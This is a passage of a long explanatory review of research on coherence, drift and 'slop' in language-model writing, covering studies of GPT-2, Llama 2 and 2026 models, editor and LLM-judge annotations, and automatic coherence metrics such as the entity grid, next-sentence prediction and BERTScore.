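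The researchers looked for the effect in longer texts by giving GPT-2 Large the first sentence of each of 5,000 web articles and letting it continue for up to 200 tokens. They then counted the tokens that the model could predict fairly well from the whole preceding text (a probability of at least 20%) but not from the last 20 tokens alone (less than 5%). These tokens made up 4.03% of the human articles and 3.62% of GPT-2's continuations generated with a common method of picking words. Coherence boosting raised GPT-2's figure to 3.95%.

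A different method of picking words, which favoured likely words a little more, raised it to 4.15% without any boosting. Some of the shortage therefore came from the picking method rather than the model, as did some of the wandering that Scarecrow's readers marked. The count is only indirect evidence of drift, because a text could repeat Natasha's name in every paragraph and still wander.

Larger models needed less correction. Whitammer and colleagues tested this on passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. The best correction for the largest GPT-3 was a third as strong as the best one for the smallest GPT-2.

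### True facts first, false ones later

Researchers also use the term "semantic drift", but with several different meanings. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) define it as a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness as a text moves away from the subject of its prompt. They mostly measured truthfulness. They had Llama 2 and several other models write biographies of 500 people, then split each biography into single facts and used a program to check them against Wikipedia.

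They then considered every possible place to cut each biography in two, and averaged the share of correct facts before the cut and the share of false facts after it. The highest average became the drift score. In their example, 88% of the facts before the cut are correct and 78% of those after it are false, which gives a score of 0.83. A score of 1 would mean that every correct fact came before every false one.

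The average drift score was 0.78 for both the largest Llama 2 model and GPT-4. Choosing the best cut inflates this score, and even a biography that gets its first few facts right and is then wrong half the time scores 0.75. A comparison with random shuffling is more informative. In more than 40% of Llama 2's biographies, true and false facts were significantly more separated than in a random order. Larger versions of Llama 2 got more facts right, but their drift scores were no better.

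Readers may not notice this kind of drift. One of the biographies begins with a correct fact about a rugby player and then invents the clubs he played for. It stays on its subject, so someone who doesn't follow rugby would have no reason to object. Another begins accurately with Queen Suthida of Thailand, then calls her a former actress, a former model, a former Miss Universe and a former Miss World. These claims are false, but most readers would first notice that the text had stopped progressing and was repeating itself, though it hadn't changed topic.

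### The right topics in the wrong order

Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022), in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, tested topics and order separately. They trained two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, on medical papers, scientific preprints and Wikipedia articles, and used them to generate whole articles. Another program predicted the heading of each generated section, such as "background" or "reception", from its text. The researchers then calculated how likely that sequence of headings was, given how often one heading follows another in real articles. One article by GPT-2 has two background sections in a row, followed by a section on personal life, and both patterns are rare in real articles.

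The results are perplexities, which measure how unpredictable a sequence is. Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the steps' probabilities. If every heading had a probability of one in four given the heading before it, the perplexity would be 4, as if the writer were choosing among four equally likely headings each time. Researchers more often calculate perplexity for the words of a text, using a language model's probabilities.

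This table shows the perplexity of the section order. Deng and colleagues trained each model once on articles with headings and once on the same articles without them.

| Articles | Real | GPT-2, with headings | GPT-2, without | GPT-Neo, with headings | GPT-Neo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 2.58 | 2.68 | 3.76 | 4.17 | 7.92 |
| Scientific preprints | 3.87 | 6.72 | 9.52 | 9.01 | 18.64 |
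| Wikipedia | 4.80 | 4.67 | 5.47 | 6.48 | 10.22 |

When trained without headings, both models put sections in a much less natural order than people do. Yet they predicted individual words almost as well as they did with headings. GPT-2's word perplexity on scientific preprints rose only from 13.94 to 14.13. A long article has thousands of words but only a few changes of section, so a model can handle those changes badly and still predict well on average. This may be why a text can be fluent from sentence to sentence but badly organised as a whole.

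Using a larger version of GPT-2 didn't improve the section order. From the smallest version to the largest, word perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 15.8 to 12.0, but the perplexity of the section order stayed between 5.5 and 5.8. Headings still made a difference when the researchers kept only articles whose sections were short enough for two neighbouring ones to fit in the model's input, so the problem wasn't just that the previous section was too far back for the model to use. Deng and colleagues left open whether much larger models would do better.

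The models had learned which topics belong together but were much worse at choosing what should come next. The researchers used a program that describes an article as a mixture of 100 topics and scores how typical the mixture is, with lower scores for more typical ones. For Wikipedia, GPT-2's articles scored 123.3 and real ones 124.7, while articles by a GPT-2 trained on medical papers scored 140.1. But the score doesn't reflect the order of topics, because shuffling an article's paragraphs wouldn't change its mixture.

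GPT-2 also tended to write the same kind of section repeatedly. An article with three background sections stays on topic but stops making progress, as the Monday passage does on a smaller scale.

Deng and colleagues checked their measure against human judgement. People labelled the sections of medical papers and decided whether the order made sense. Real papers scored 0.87. GPT-2's papers scored 0.88 when it had trained with headings and 0.71 when it hadn't, and GPT-Neo trained without headings scored 0.50. These judgements agree well with the perplexity of the section order, at least when people are looking for problems with order. Someone reading a single article for its content might not notice or mind a second background section.

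### Tidy plots in the fiction of 2026

Long stories by recent models differ from human ones in nearly the opposite way. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories and used a model to infer a prompt that could have led to each one. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote a story for every prompt. With the human originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

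The researchers wanted to know whether plot and storytelling, without the wording, would separate the human stories from the rest. A model reduced a sample of 600 stories to outlines, compared the outlines of stories that shared a prompt, and proposed questions whose answers differed between them, such as how often a story jumps in time. Another model then answered the resulting 304 questions for every story, choosing from a fixed set of answers to each. Its answers agreed well with those of two human annotators on a small sample (average kappa 0.84). The researchers removed 47 questions that touched on style and trained a classifier on the answers to the other 257.

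The classifier achieved a macro-F1 of 93.2%, which is the average of its F1 scores for human and AI stories. The F1 score for human stories combines the share of them that the classifier finds with the share of its "human" labels that are right. Because five-sixths of the stories are by AI, a program that labelled every story "AI" would have an accuracy of 83% but a macro-F1 of only about 45%. Plot alone is therefore enough to tell whether most stories are by a human or AI, although classifiers that used the wording did better, at 99.9%. Plot was still enough after Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overblown prose.

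These are some of the larger differences:

| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The main character's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
| The ending turns on inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Physical sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The main character is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
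| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

Three of the five models wrote stories about half as long as the human ones. A short story has less room for subplots, so the difference in length may have widened some of the gaps in the table. It doesn't explain the classifier's success, because the classifier did equally well when Russell and colleagues matched the stories for length.

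Most of these features give a story a clear direction. In the AI stories, one event leads clearly to the next, the main character resolves the problem, and few loose ends remain. The human stories use more flashbacks and more often end ambiguously. If anything, a reader might complain that an AI story's direction is too obvious.

A few of the differences could still make a story seem to stall. Events in Claude's stories build up less than in those by any other model or the human authors, and the stories tend to end quietly. Gemini's stories tend to continue for some time after the main conflict is over. A narrator who states a lesson that the plot has already made clear adds nothing new, much like sentence 3 of the Monday passage. But plenty of admired fiction is quiet, and Russell and colleagues didn't ask readers whether any of the stories dragged.

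The study gives better evidence that machine-written stories resemble one another. When the researchers compared the six stories for each prompt, the human one had the most unusual combination of features 57.8% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. But a reader may enjoy one tidy story about grief and acceptance, and would have to read many more like it to notice that they all end the same way.

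Some of the likeness between the models' stories comes from the prompts they share. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) reanalysed 51,240 of the AI stories, comparing how far apart two models' stories were when the prompt was the same and when the prompts were different but similar. The average distance was about 41% smaller with the same prompt. This reduction fell to 25% when the analysis used only prompts that had a very close match.

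The index does not measure how alike the models are in general. If all five models wrote the same story whatever the prompt, changing the prompt would make no difference and the index would be zero. A high index could just mean that the prompts are detailed and the models follow them. Sedaghat Payam therefore warns against treating the result as a tendency the models have independently of the prompts. The analysis also leaves out the human stories, so we can't tell from it whether five human authors given the same prompt would have written equally similar stories.

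### Are human stories more coherent?

In *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared much shorter stories. People and five models that can process images wrote stories for the same 60 sequences of pictures. The researchers averaged five scores for each story into one measure of narrative coherence. The human stories scored higher, averaging 0.50, while the models' averages ranged from 0.32 to 0.46.

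| What raises the score | People | GPT-4o | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent mentions of a small number of people and things | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58–0.73 |
| Varied unstated links between neighbouring parts, such as cause or time | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Changes of topic between neighbouring parts | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.26–0.38 |
| Characters who stay in the story | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.08–0.38 |
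| A close match with the characters in the pictures | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15–0.53 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.32–0.45 |

Topic changes raise a story's score here. That makes some sense because a story has to move on, and the Monday passage would rightly get a low score. But the onion passage would get a high one. The choice also affects the result. If we leave topic changes out of the average, the gap between people and GPT-4o shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.02. If we count them as a fault, by using 1 minus the score, GPT-4o scores slightly higher than people, 0.54 to 0.53.

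Length also matters, because a longer story usually mentions more people and things, which lowers the score in the first row. The models' stories were more than twice as long as the human ones, at 177 words against 76. Ilinykh and colleagues then collected longer human stories, using more detailed instructions, and gave the models the same instructions. The human score for that row fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.64 to 0.66. The overall human lead over GPT-4o shrank to about 0.01, although the other four models remained between 0.07 and 0.10 behind. The human advantage therefore depends a good deal on the model, the length of the stories and how one defines coherence.

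The types of link are more informative about direction than the average is. Neighbouring parts of the human stories were more often linked by cause, whereas most of the models relied more on one thing happening after another. For a picture of a classroom, GPT-4o begins, "In a lively classroom, Reese eagerly raises her hand", and goes on to describe what else is visible. One of the human writers begins, "Reese was in it to win it", which gives Reese a motive that the reader can follow from one picture to the next.

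This seems to conflict with StoryScope, where the AI stories had the tighter chains of cause and effect. The task may explain the difference. A model that has to write text for each picture can easily end up describing the pictures in turn, whereas the StoryScope prompts came with a premise. GPT-4o is also considerably older than the models in StoryScope.

The human stories were also less predictable. Three of the models were used to measure the stories' perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the words less well, and the human stories had a higher average with all three. With Qwen3-VL, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.6, while the averages for the models' stories were between 3.1 and 4.3. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026), who also worked on the comparison, concludes that human narrative is both less predictable and more cohesive, and describes the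 models' stories as often wordy and merely descriptive.

The finding about predictability is the better supported of the two, since it held for all three judges and both sets of instructions. It fits the complaint that recent AI prose contains little information for its length, because a sentence that a reader could have guessed adds little. But perplexity measures how hard the words are for a language model to predict. An odd spelling raises it, as does a plot twist, and a list of random words would have a higher perplexity than any of the stories.

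Ilinykh and colleagues didn't ask readers to rate the stories, so we don't know whether people found the predictable ones aimless. Researchers could test this by showing readers a story one sentence at a time, as in the CoheSentia study, and asking after each sentence whether they had learned anything new and what they expected next.

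## What do readers object to in recent AI prose?

Readers of text from models of 2019 to 2023 often complained that a passage changed the subject, left out something they needed or made no sense. With later models, they mostly complain about prose that makes sense but has little content, or that follows a formula. People often call such writing "slop", meaning text that reads as low-quality, unwanted AI output, whoever wrote it. The most detailed studies of these complaints used models from 2024, and only a few studies from 2026 have tested how readers react to current ones.

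### What professional writers change

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid professional writers to edit AI prose and label its faults. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 generated 1,057 paragraphs of about 200 words each. Most were fiction, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice. The researchers had already instructed the models to avoid some of these faults by leaving out clichés and ornamental language and relying on subtext.

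Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories, each raised by at least four of the writers. Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to the full set, about eight per paragraph.

| Fault | Share of edits | Example of what a writer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | 28% | A sky that "seemed to hover", changed to "hovered" |
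| Poor sentence structure | 20% | One long sentence about a drunken friend, split into several short ones |
| Needless exposition | 18% | "a concrete behemoth", cut from a description of an expressway |
| Cliché | 17% | A realisation that "settled over her like a heavy blanket" |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, shifts of tense | 17% together | Sobs from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" |

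The list has no category for going off topic or for contradiction. A 200-word paragraph leaves little room for either, but Scarecrow's readers also saw one paragraph at a time and still often found GPT-3 off-prompt. The change is therefore probably due in part to the models. It may also be due to the readers, because a writer polishing a story looks for different things than a crowd worker searching for errors.

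Some edits replaced a hint with a fact. One model wrote of "the unsaid words that floated between them", a phrase that would fit almost any awkward silence. The writer who edited it specified that the character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black.

Writers scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before editing it. Paragraphs that scored 2 received about ten edits on average, and those that scored 10 received two or three. Awkward wording and clichés became rarer as the score rose, but needless exposition and lack of detail were about as common in high-scoring paragraphs as in low-scoring ones.

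Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing how the versions differed. The versions edited by a writer had an average rank of 1.5, those edited by a language model 2.0 and the unedited ones 2.5, where 1 was best, so other writers agreed that the edits were improvements. The language models did no better when the researchers showed them the passages a writer had marked than when they had to find weak passages themselves, apparently because they found it harder to fix faults than to find them.

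Fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected texts) can remove much of what readers dislike. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 expert writers competed with three language models to imitate a particular author in 200 to 450 words. The writers and 131 other people judged the results blind. The models reached expert level after fine-tuning on high-quality books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) includes an AI imitation of Junot Díaz that three expert readers all thought was closer to his style than a trained writer's attempt. One found the human version too restrained and formal. The paragraphs that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected came from models without such fine-tuning.

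### The seven codes of slop

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to turn the popular complaint into something researchers could measure. They asked 19 people to define slop and list its characteristics. Six worked in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and five in writing. The others came from machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Eleven of the 19 had already come across the word used about AI.

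Irrelevance was the most common complaint (nine mentions), followed by factual errors and repetition (seven each) and incoherence (six). The researchers sorted the answers into categories, tested the categories with five professional copy-editors, and settled on seven after discussing them with the editors. The examples below come from the instructions given to the editors. The last column shows how well three editors later agreed on whether a text had the fault.

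| Code | Complaint | Example | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words, little information | "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation" | 0.17 |
| Relevance | Doesn't serve the question or topic | A list of the health benefits of running, for someone who asked how to run a faster marathon | 0.17 |
| Factuality | False or misleading | Research by a Harvard scientist who doesn't exist | 0.18 |
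| Bias | One-sided, or without a point of view where the text needs one | Economic policies that were "universally beneficial" | 0.15 |
| Structure | Repetitive or formulaic | Three sentences in a row about a project's success | 0.13 |
| Coherence | Badly organised or hard to follow | "Polar bears are mammals. Ice cream melts in warm weather." | 0.11 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or wrong for the setting | "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry." | 0.01 |

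Coherence has a narrower meaning here than in linguistics. Reinhart would also count irrelevance as a failure of coherence. The passage about the library that closes on Mondays is flawed because its density is low.

Three of the copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, did the main annotation. Each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to questions. The articles averaged 871 words and came from a study of how well frequent ChatGPT users recognise AI text. That study's collection pairs newspaper and magazine articles with versions by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Models such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 wrote the answers, which averaged 55 words, in response to real Bing search queries. The editors decided whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages and gave each passage at least one code.

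### Do editors agree about slop?

All three editors read the same 45 articles and ten answers, and they often marked the same passages. They all objected, for instance, to a digression about how Roman physicians treated injured gladiators. They also all marked the repetition in an article that twice mentions a "secret code" near the sell-by date. The average overlap between the marks of the three pairs of editors was 0.80, 0.64 and 0.67, where 1 would mean that one editor had marked everything the other did.

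Like Scarecrow's figures, these overstate the agreement, because the researchers measured overlap paragraph by paragraph and counted it as perfect agreement when neither editor had marked anything in a paragraph. The two editors with the highest overlap also marked the fewest passages, about four and six per article compared with 13 for the third editor, so unmarked paragraphs probably explain part of their higher score.

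The editors barely agreed on which whole texts were slop. The kappas for the three pairs of editors were −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01, or −0.15, 0.29 and 0.06 for the news articles alone. Shaib and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when a label is rare, but the editors called about 35% of the texts slop. The paper also reports Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement less affected by rare labels, which was only 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16.

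Some of the disagreement may come from asking the editors for a first impression, before they had examined the text in detail. They also seem to have cared about different things. When Shaib and colleagues analysed the editors separately, one editor's verdicts were associated with low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias, another's reliably only with low density, and the third's with no code at all. A difference in strictness can't be the whole explanation, because if the editors had noticed the same faults and one was harder to please, the strict editor would have agreed with nearly all of the lenient editor's slop labels, and kappa would have been clearly above 0.

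### Which faults go with the label?

The researchers then pooled the editors' marks and ran a regression to estimate how strongly each code predicted the slop label. Across all the texts, every code significantly predicted a higher chance of the label. Relevance had the largest coefficient, at 0.06, but density and tone each had 0.05, so the difference is too small to make much of the ranking.

In the news articles, the significant codes were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias, whereas in the short answers, factual errors and poor structure predicted the label best. This is plausible because 55 words leave little room for padding or digression, and a wrong answer is useless even if it is well written.

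Editors were more likely to label a text slop if they marked more passages in it, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the answers. The procedure probably created some of this link, because the editors chose the label first and were told to mark passages if they had called the text slop, although they could also mark passages in other texts. Editors who had just called an article slop may also have found more wrong with it, as Hosking and colleagues' readers did with responses they disliked. The regression therefore shows only which complaints accompany the slop label.

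### Can language models recognise slop?

Researchers often use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate or label text in place of a human reader. Shaib and colleagues gave three such judges the same guide as the editors and compared their labels with the human labels.

| Judge | Texts it called slop | Kappa with the human labels | Share of its slop labels that were right | Share of human-labelled slop it found |
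|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.01 | 38% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | −0.01 | 25% | 8% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.03 | 42% | 8% |
| Copy-editors | 34% | – | – | – |

The editors' kappas with one another also averaged about 0, so the models' kappas don't show that they judged worse than people. But the models used the label less often than the editors did, and chose poorly when they used it. When GPT-5 applied the label, it matched the human labels 38% of the time, compared with 34% for texts picked at random.

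The models were also bad at finding faulty passages. The editors had marked only 14% of the text that GPT-5 marked, and GPT-5 found 11% of what the editors had marked. Showing it up to five examples made little difference. Qwen 7B, a much smaller model, reached 32% and 30% on the same measures after training on marked examples, so a program can partly learn the pattern in the editors' marks. In explaining its marks, o3-mini mostly cited low density. It cited relevance, coherence and tone much less, though the editors cited them often.

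GPT-5 appeared to do better when the researchers asked about one code at a time. It then marked at least one passage in 80% of the news articles, and the editors had also marked passages in 81% of those articles. But the editors marked passages in 82% of all the articles, so a program that picked every article would have been right slightly more often. Shaib and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model and the editors largely agree about which articles contain faults.

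### Complaints about the models of 2026

The best evidence on current models comes from academic prose, whose readers have begun to complain about needless contrasts and qualifications. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than", as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". They found it about seven times as often in language-processing papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. Two of the researchers then read 1,000 uses in context, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. One marked 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses, and the other marked 8.3% and 0%.

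The readers rarely objected to the same sentences. One marked 91 uses as annoying and the other 66, but they agreed on only 19 of these, and kappa was 0.18. Each still had a considerable chance of finding at least one annoying use in a typical 2026 paper, because the phrase comes up so often. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying the first reader, a paper with six uses (the median) has a chance of 1 − 0.885⁶, or about 52%, of containing at least one that does. Across all the 2026 papers, Zamaraeva and colleagues put the figure at 51% for one reader and 42% for the other.

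Both readers expected the newer papers to annoy them, and one reported becoming more sensitive as the work went on. Neither knew where a sentence came from, so these problems affect the overall rates more than the difference between 2019 and 2026.

The authorship of the 2026 papers is unknown, so the researchers also had current models write papers from real titles and abstracts. In first drafts by GPT-5.6-sol, the phrase almost never annoyed either reader. After the model revised them in response to a critical review, 33% of uses annoyed one reader and 19% annoyed the other. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which only one reader judged, the share rose from 10% to 23%. GPT-6-sol already used the phrase in annoying ways in its first drafts.

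The uses that annoyed readers tended to dismiss the alternative, sometimes one that nobody would defend. Readers were also annoyed by disavowals, in which writers decline to make a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In the set that mixed GPT papers with real ones, disavowals annoyed one reader 52% of the time, compared with 9% for other uses. The figures for the second reader were 21% and 5%.

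*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit in whole sentences. The researchers asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that the text would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analyse results, GPT-6-astra wrote 1.30 qualifying sentences per 100 words that had no basis in the material it was given, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's versions. None of the models added such sentences when asked only to polish the text.

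Some of GPT-6-astra's caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked its changes against the full papers and found that the authors had usually overstated the claims it withdrew. But most of the qualifications it added gave a careful reader no new information. In a small study, human readers found the revised paragraphs harder to read, while AI reviewers rated them clearer and gave them higher scores. The AI reviewers' scores fell when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. Relying on an LLM judge to improve a paper may therefore make it worse for human readers.

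Faults of this general kind are also associated with weaker research. *Science or Slop?* (2026) describes a program that looks for recurring weaknesses of AI-written papers. In a test on papers written by people, those that looked more like AI work had tended to get lower ratings from human reviewers for soundness and contribution as well as presentation.

Another complaint is that current models' prose is too compressed. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) reports that the leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects, and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the report the committee wrote". The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations and varied between models. The researchers attribute this style to companies increasingly training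 models to be correct and efficient at tasks such as mathematics and programming, which favours dense text over text that is easy to understand (The Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*).

This complaint is nearly the opposite of the one about wordiness in 2024 models, but both can apply to the same page. A sentence can repeat the one before it and still be so compressed that a reader has to read it twice.

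## How do automatic coherence metrics work?

Human judgement is the gold standard for evaluating generated text, according to Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, but it is expensive. Researchers have therefore written programs that give a text, or a collection of texts, a coherence score without a human reader. These automatic coherence metrics calculate very different things, and two short invented passages will help to show what each one responds to. The first contains an irrelevant sentence:

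> The professor spilled acid on a student. The professor plays the violin. The student rinsed off the acid.

The second has a relevant sentence in its place:

> The professor spilled acid on a student. The professor called the nurse. The student rinsed off the acid.

### The entity grid

Coherent texts tend to return to a few people or things, and often make them the subject of the sentence. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, based a metric on this pattern. Their program makes a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity (a person or thing the text mentions). It writes S where the entity is the subject of the sentence, O where it is the object, X where it has some other role, and a dash where it is absent. The violin passage gives this grid:

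| Sentence | professor | acid | student | violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | X | – |
| 2 | S | – | – | O |
| 3 | – | O | S | – |

The program then reads down each column and counts the transitions from one sentence to the next. The professor's column has one transition from S to S and one from S to a dash. The four columns have eight transitions in all:

| Transition | S to S | S to – | X to – | – to S | O to – | – to O |
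|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |

The other ten possible transitions have a share of zero. To get a score, the program multiplies each share by a weight and adds the results. It learns the weights from examples, so that transitions typical of coherent texts raise the score.

The grid for the nurse passage is identical except that its last column is headed "nurse" instead of "violin", so the two passages get the same score whatever the weights are. The grid records where an entity appears and in what role, but not what the sentence says about it. A sentence about onions would change the grid, because the professor would no longer appear in the second row.

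### The shuffling test

The program learns the weights from pairs of texts in which one is known to be more coherent. Barzilay and Lapata made such pairs by taking 100 news articles about earthquakes and 100 reports of aviation accidents and putting the sentences of each text into as many as 20 random orders. For each set, the program searched for weights that scored the originals above their shuffled versions.

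They tested the program in the same way, by having it pick the original from pairs of new texts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The full version of the entity grid was right 87.2% of the time for texts about earthquakes and 90.4% for texts about accidents. But when they trained it on the earthquake texts and tested it on the accident texts, accuracy fell to 67.0%, so the weights partly reflected patterns specific to one kind of writing.

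Shuffling sentences became the standard test of coherence models because it provides thousands of labelled examples without needing human readers to judge them. Barzilay and Lapata themselves warned that shuffled texts only partly resemble the incoherent texts people come across. A badly organised email, for example, doesn't usually look like a good one with its sentences in random order.

The test also can't show whether a model recognises irrelevance or padding, because the original and shuffled versions contain the same sentences. It assumes that the original order is better, which is hardly true of the passage about the library that closes on Mondays, where most of the sentences could come in any order.

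Lai and Tetreault found further evidence against the shuffling test when they compared models on everyday writing. One of their models averages its representations of a text's sentences, so it ignores their order and could only guess on the test. Yet it predicted experts' coherence labels nearly as well as the best models. Lai and Tetreault also observed that a disorganised text usually needs rewriting as well as reordering, and they advised researchers to stop relying on the shuffling test.

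### Four finer tests

Pishdad, Fancellu and colleagues (2020), in *How coherent are neural models of coherence?*, proposed four other tests. Each pairs an original text with a version that has one particular kind of damage:

- **Connecting words.** The program replaces a connecting word or phrase with one that has a different meaning, such as "at the same time" with "thereafter".
- **Nouns and verbs.** It replaces a noun or verb with a related word that fits the sentence but not the text, such as "bought" with "sold".
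- **Topic.** It joins half of one document to half of another.
- **Ending.** It pairs a short story with a wrong final sentence. In one story, Karen agrees to go to a concert with her new roommate, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is that they became good friends, and the wrong one is that Karen hated her roommate.

The researchers ran these tests on several neural networks that had done well on the shuffling test. ParSeq combines sentences into paragraphs and paragraphs into a document. CohLSTM tracks how the most similar parts of neighbouring sentences change through the text. UNC combines a comparison of neighbouring sentences with a summary of the whole document. The table shows how often each network scored the original higher, where guessing would give 50%.

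| Damage | Texts | ParSeq | CohLSTM | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled sentences | Stories | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| Shuffled sentences | News | 91% | 62% | 93% |
| Connecting words replaced | News | 64% | 79% | 95% |
| Nouns or verbs replaced | News | 48% | 98% | 94% |
| Different topic in one half | Stories | 92% | 68% | 95% |
| Different topic in one half | News | 70% | 52% | 71% |
| Ending taken from another story | Stories | 81% | 93% | 92% |
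| Wrong ending written by a person | Stories | 50% | 50% | 74% |

A model can pass the shuffling test and fail other tests of coherence, so the shuffling test doesn't measure coherence in general. ParSeq recognised 91% of the original news articles when the alternative was shuffled, but did no better than chance when the alternative had the wrong nouns or verbs. CohLSTM had the opposite pattern on the same articles. On stories, CohLSTM was good at the shuffling test and at rejecting endings from other stories, but did no better than chance at choosing the ending that suited the story's character.

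The models scored low on endings written by people partly because the training stories came without such endings, so Pishdad and colleagues had to train the models on endings from other stories. The test is still relevant to coherence even though choosing Karen's ending requires knowledge of how people behave, because readers use that knowledge whenever they judge whether a story makes sense. A fluent writer is also more likely to get a character's motives wrong than to end with a sentence from someone else's story.

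The new tests have weaknesses too. More than 85% of the replacements for "and" were "but", "or" or "as", so a model might learn to penalise those words without learning anything about coherence. Readers also didn't check that the changes made each text worse. Changing "at the same time" to "thereafter" changes a report's meaning, but someone who hasn't seen the original may find nothing wrong with it. The tests are good evidence that shuffling is too narrow a test, but passing all four wouldn't prove that a model measures coherence either.

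### Predicting the next sentence

Another family of metrics estimates how well each sentence follows the one before it. It grew out of BERT, a language model from Google that turns text into numbers for other programs to use. BERT was trained on pairs of passages (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). In half of the pairs, the second passage followed the first in the original text, and in the other half it came from a random place in the training texts. BERT learned to tell the two kinds apart with 97% to 98% accuracy.

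This task, next-sentence prediction, is easier than judging coherence. A random passage is usually about a different topic, so a program can succeed by checking whether the topics match. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) makes this criticism, and *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (2022) adds that simple word counts, which ignore word order, are a good way to compare topics.

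*ALBERT* (2019), which describes a later version of BERT, replaced this with a harder task. The model is given two neighbouring passages and must predict whether they are in their original order or swapped. The topic no longer helps, because both passages come from the same document. But other shortcuts remain. In one example from *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods*, the first sentence says that the archaeologist Audrey Henshall was born in 1927 and graduated in 1949, and the second describes her job from 1960 to 1971. A program could order them using only the dates.

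*RoViST* (2022) turns this task into a metric for stories. It estimates the probability that each sentence follows the one before it, and averages the results. If the four pairs in a five-sentence story got 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 (invented figures), the story would score 0.73, so the three good links would largely hide the bad one. The passage that moves from a library to onions could score even higher, because each step is easy to follow and the metric never compares the last sentence with the first.

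### Measuring similarity

A program can also represent the meaning of a word or sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. One of the methods that Barzilay and Lapata compared with their grid averages this similarity over all neighbouring sentences:

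coherence = [cos(sentence 1, sentence 2) + cos(sentence 2, sentence 3) + …] / number of pairs

The simplest version counts shared words. The first sentence of the violin passage has four content words ("professor", "spilled", "acid", "student") and the second has three. They share only "professor", so their cosine is 1/√(4 × 3), or 0.29. The second and third sentences share none, which makes the average 0.14. The nurse passage also gets 0.14, so word counting doesn't distinguish the two.

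Embeddings learned from large collections of text can do better, because "nurse" tends to appear near words about accidents. With such embeddings the similarities might be as follows (illustrative numbers):

| Passage | Sentences 1 and 2 | Sentences 2 and 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Violin | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

This method would therefore penalise the irrelevant sentence, which the entity grid would not. But greater similarity always raises the score, so a text that repeated one sentence ten times would get a perfect 1. The Monday passage would also score well because it keeps saying almost the same thing.

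### Comparing a text with a reference

BERTScore uses embeddings to compare a generated text with a reference, usually a human-written text for the same task. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it to recognise paraphrases. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", older metrics that count matching words give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

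BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other:

recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine with any candidate token

precision = average, over the candidate's tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token

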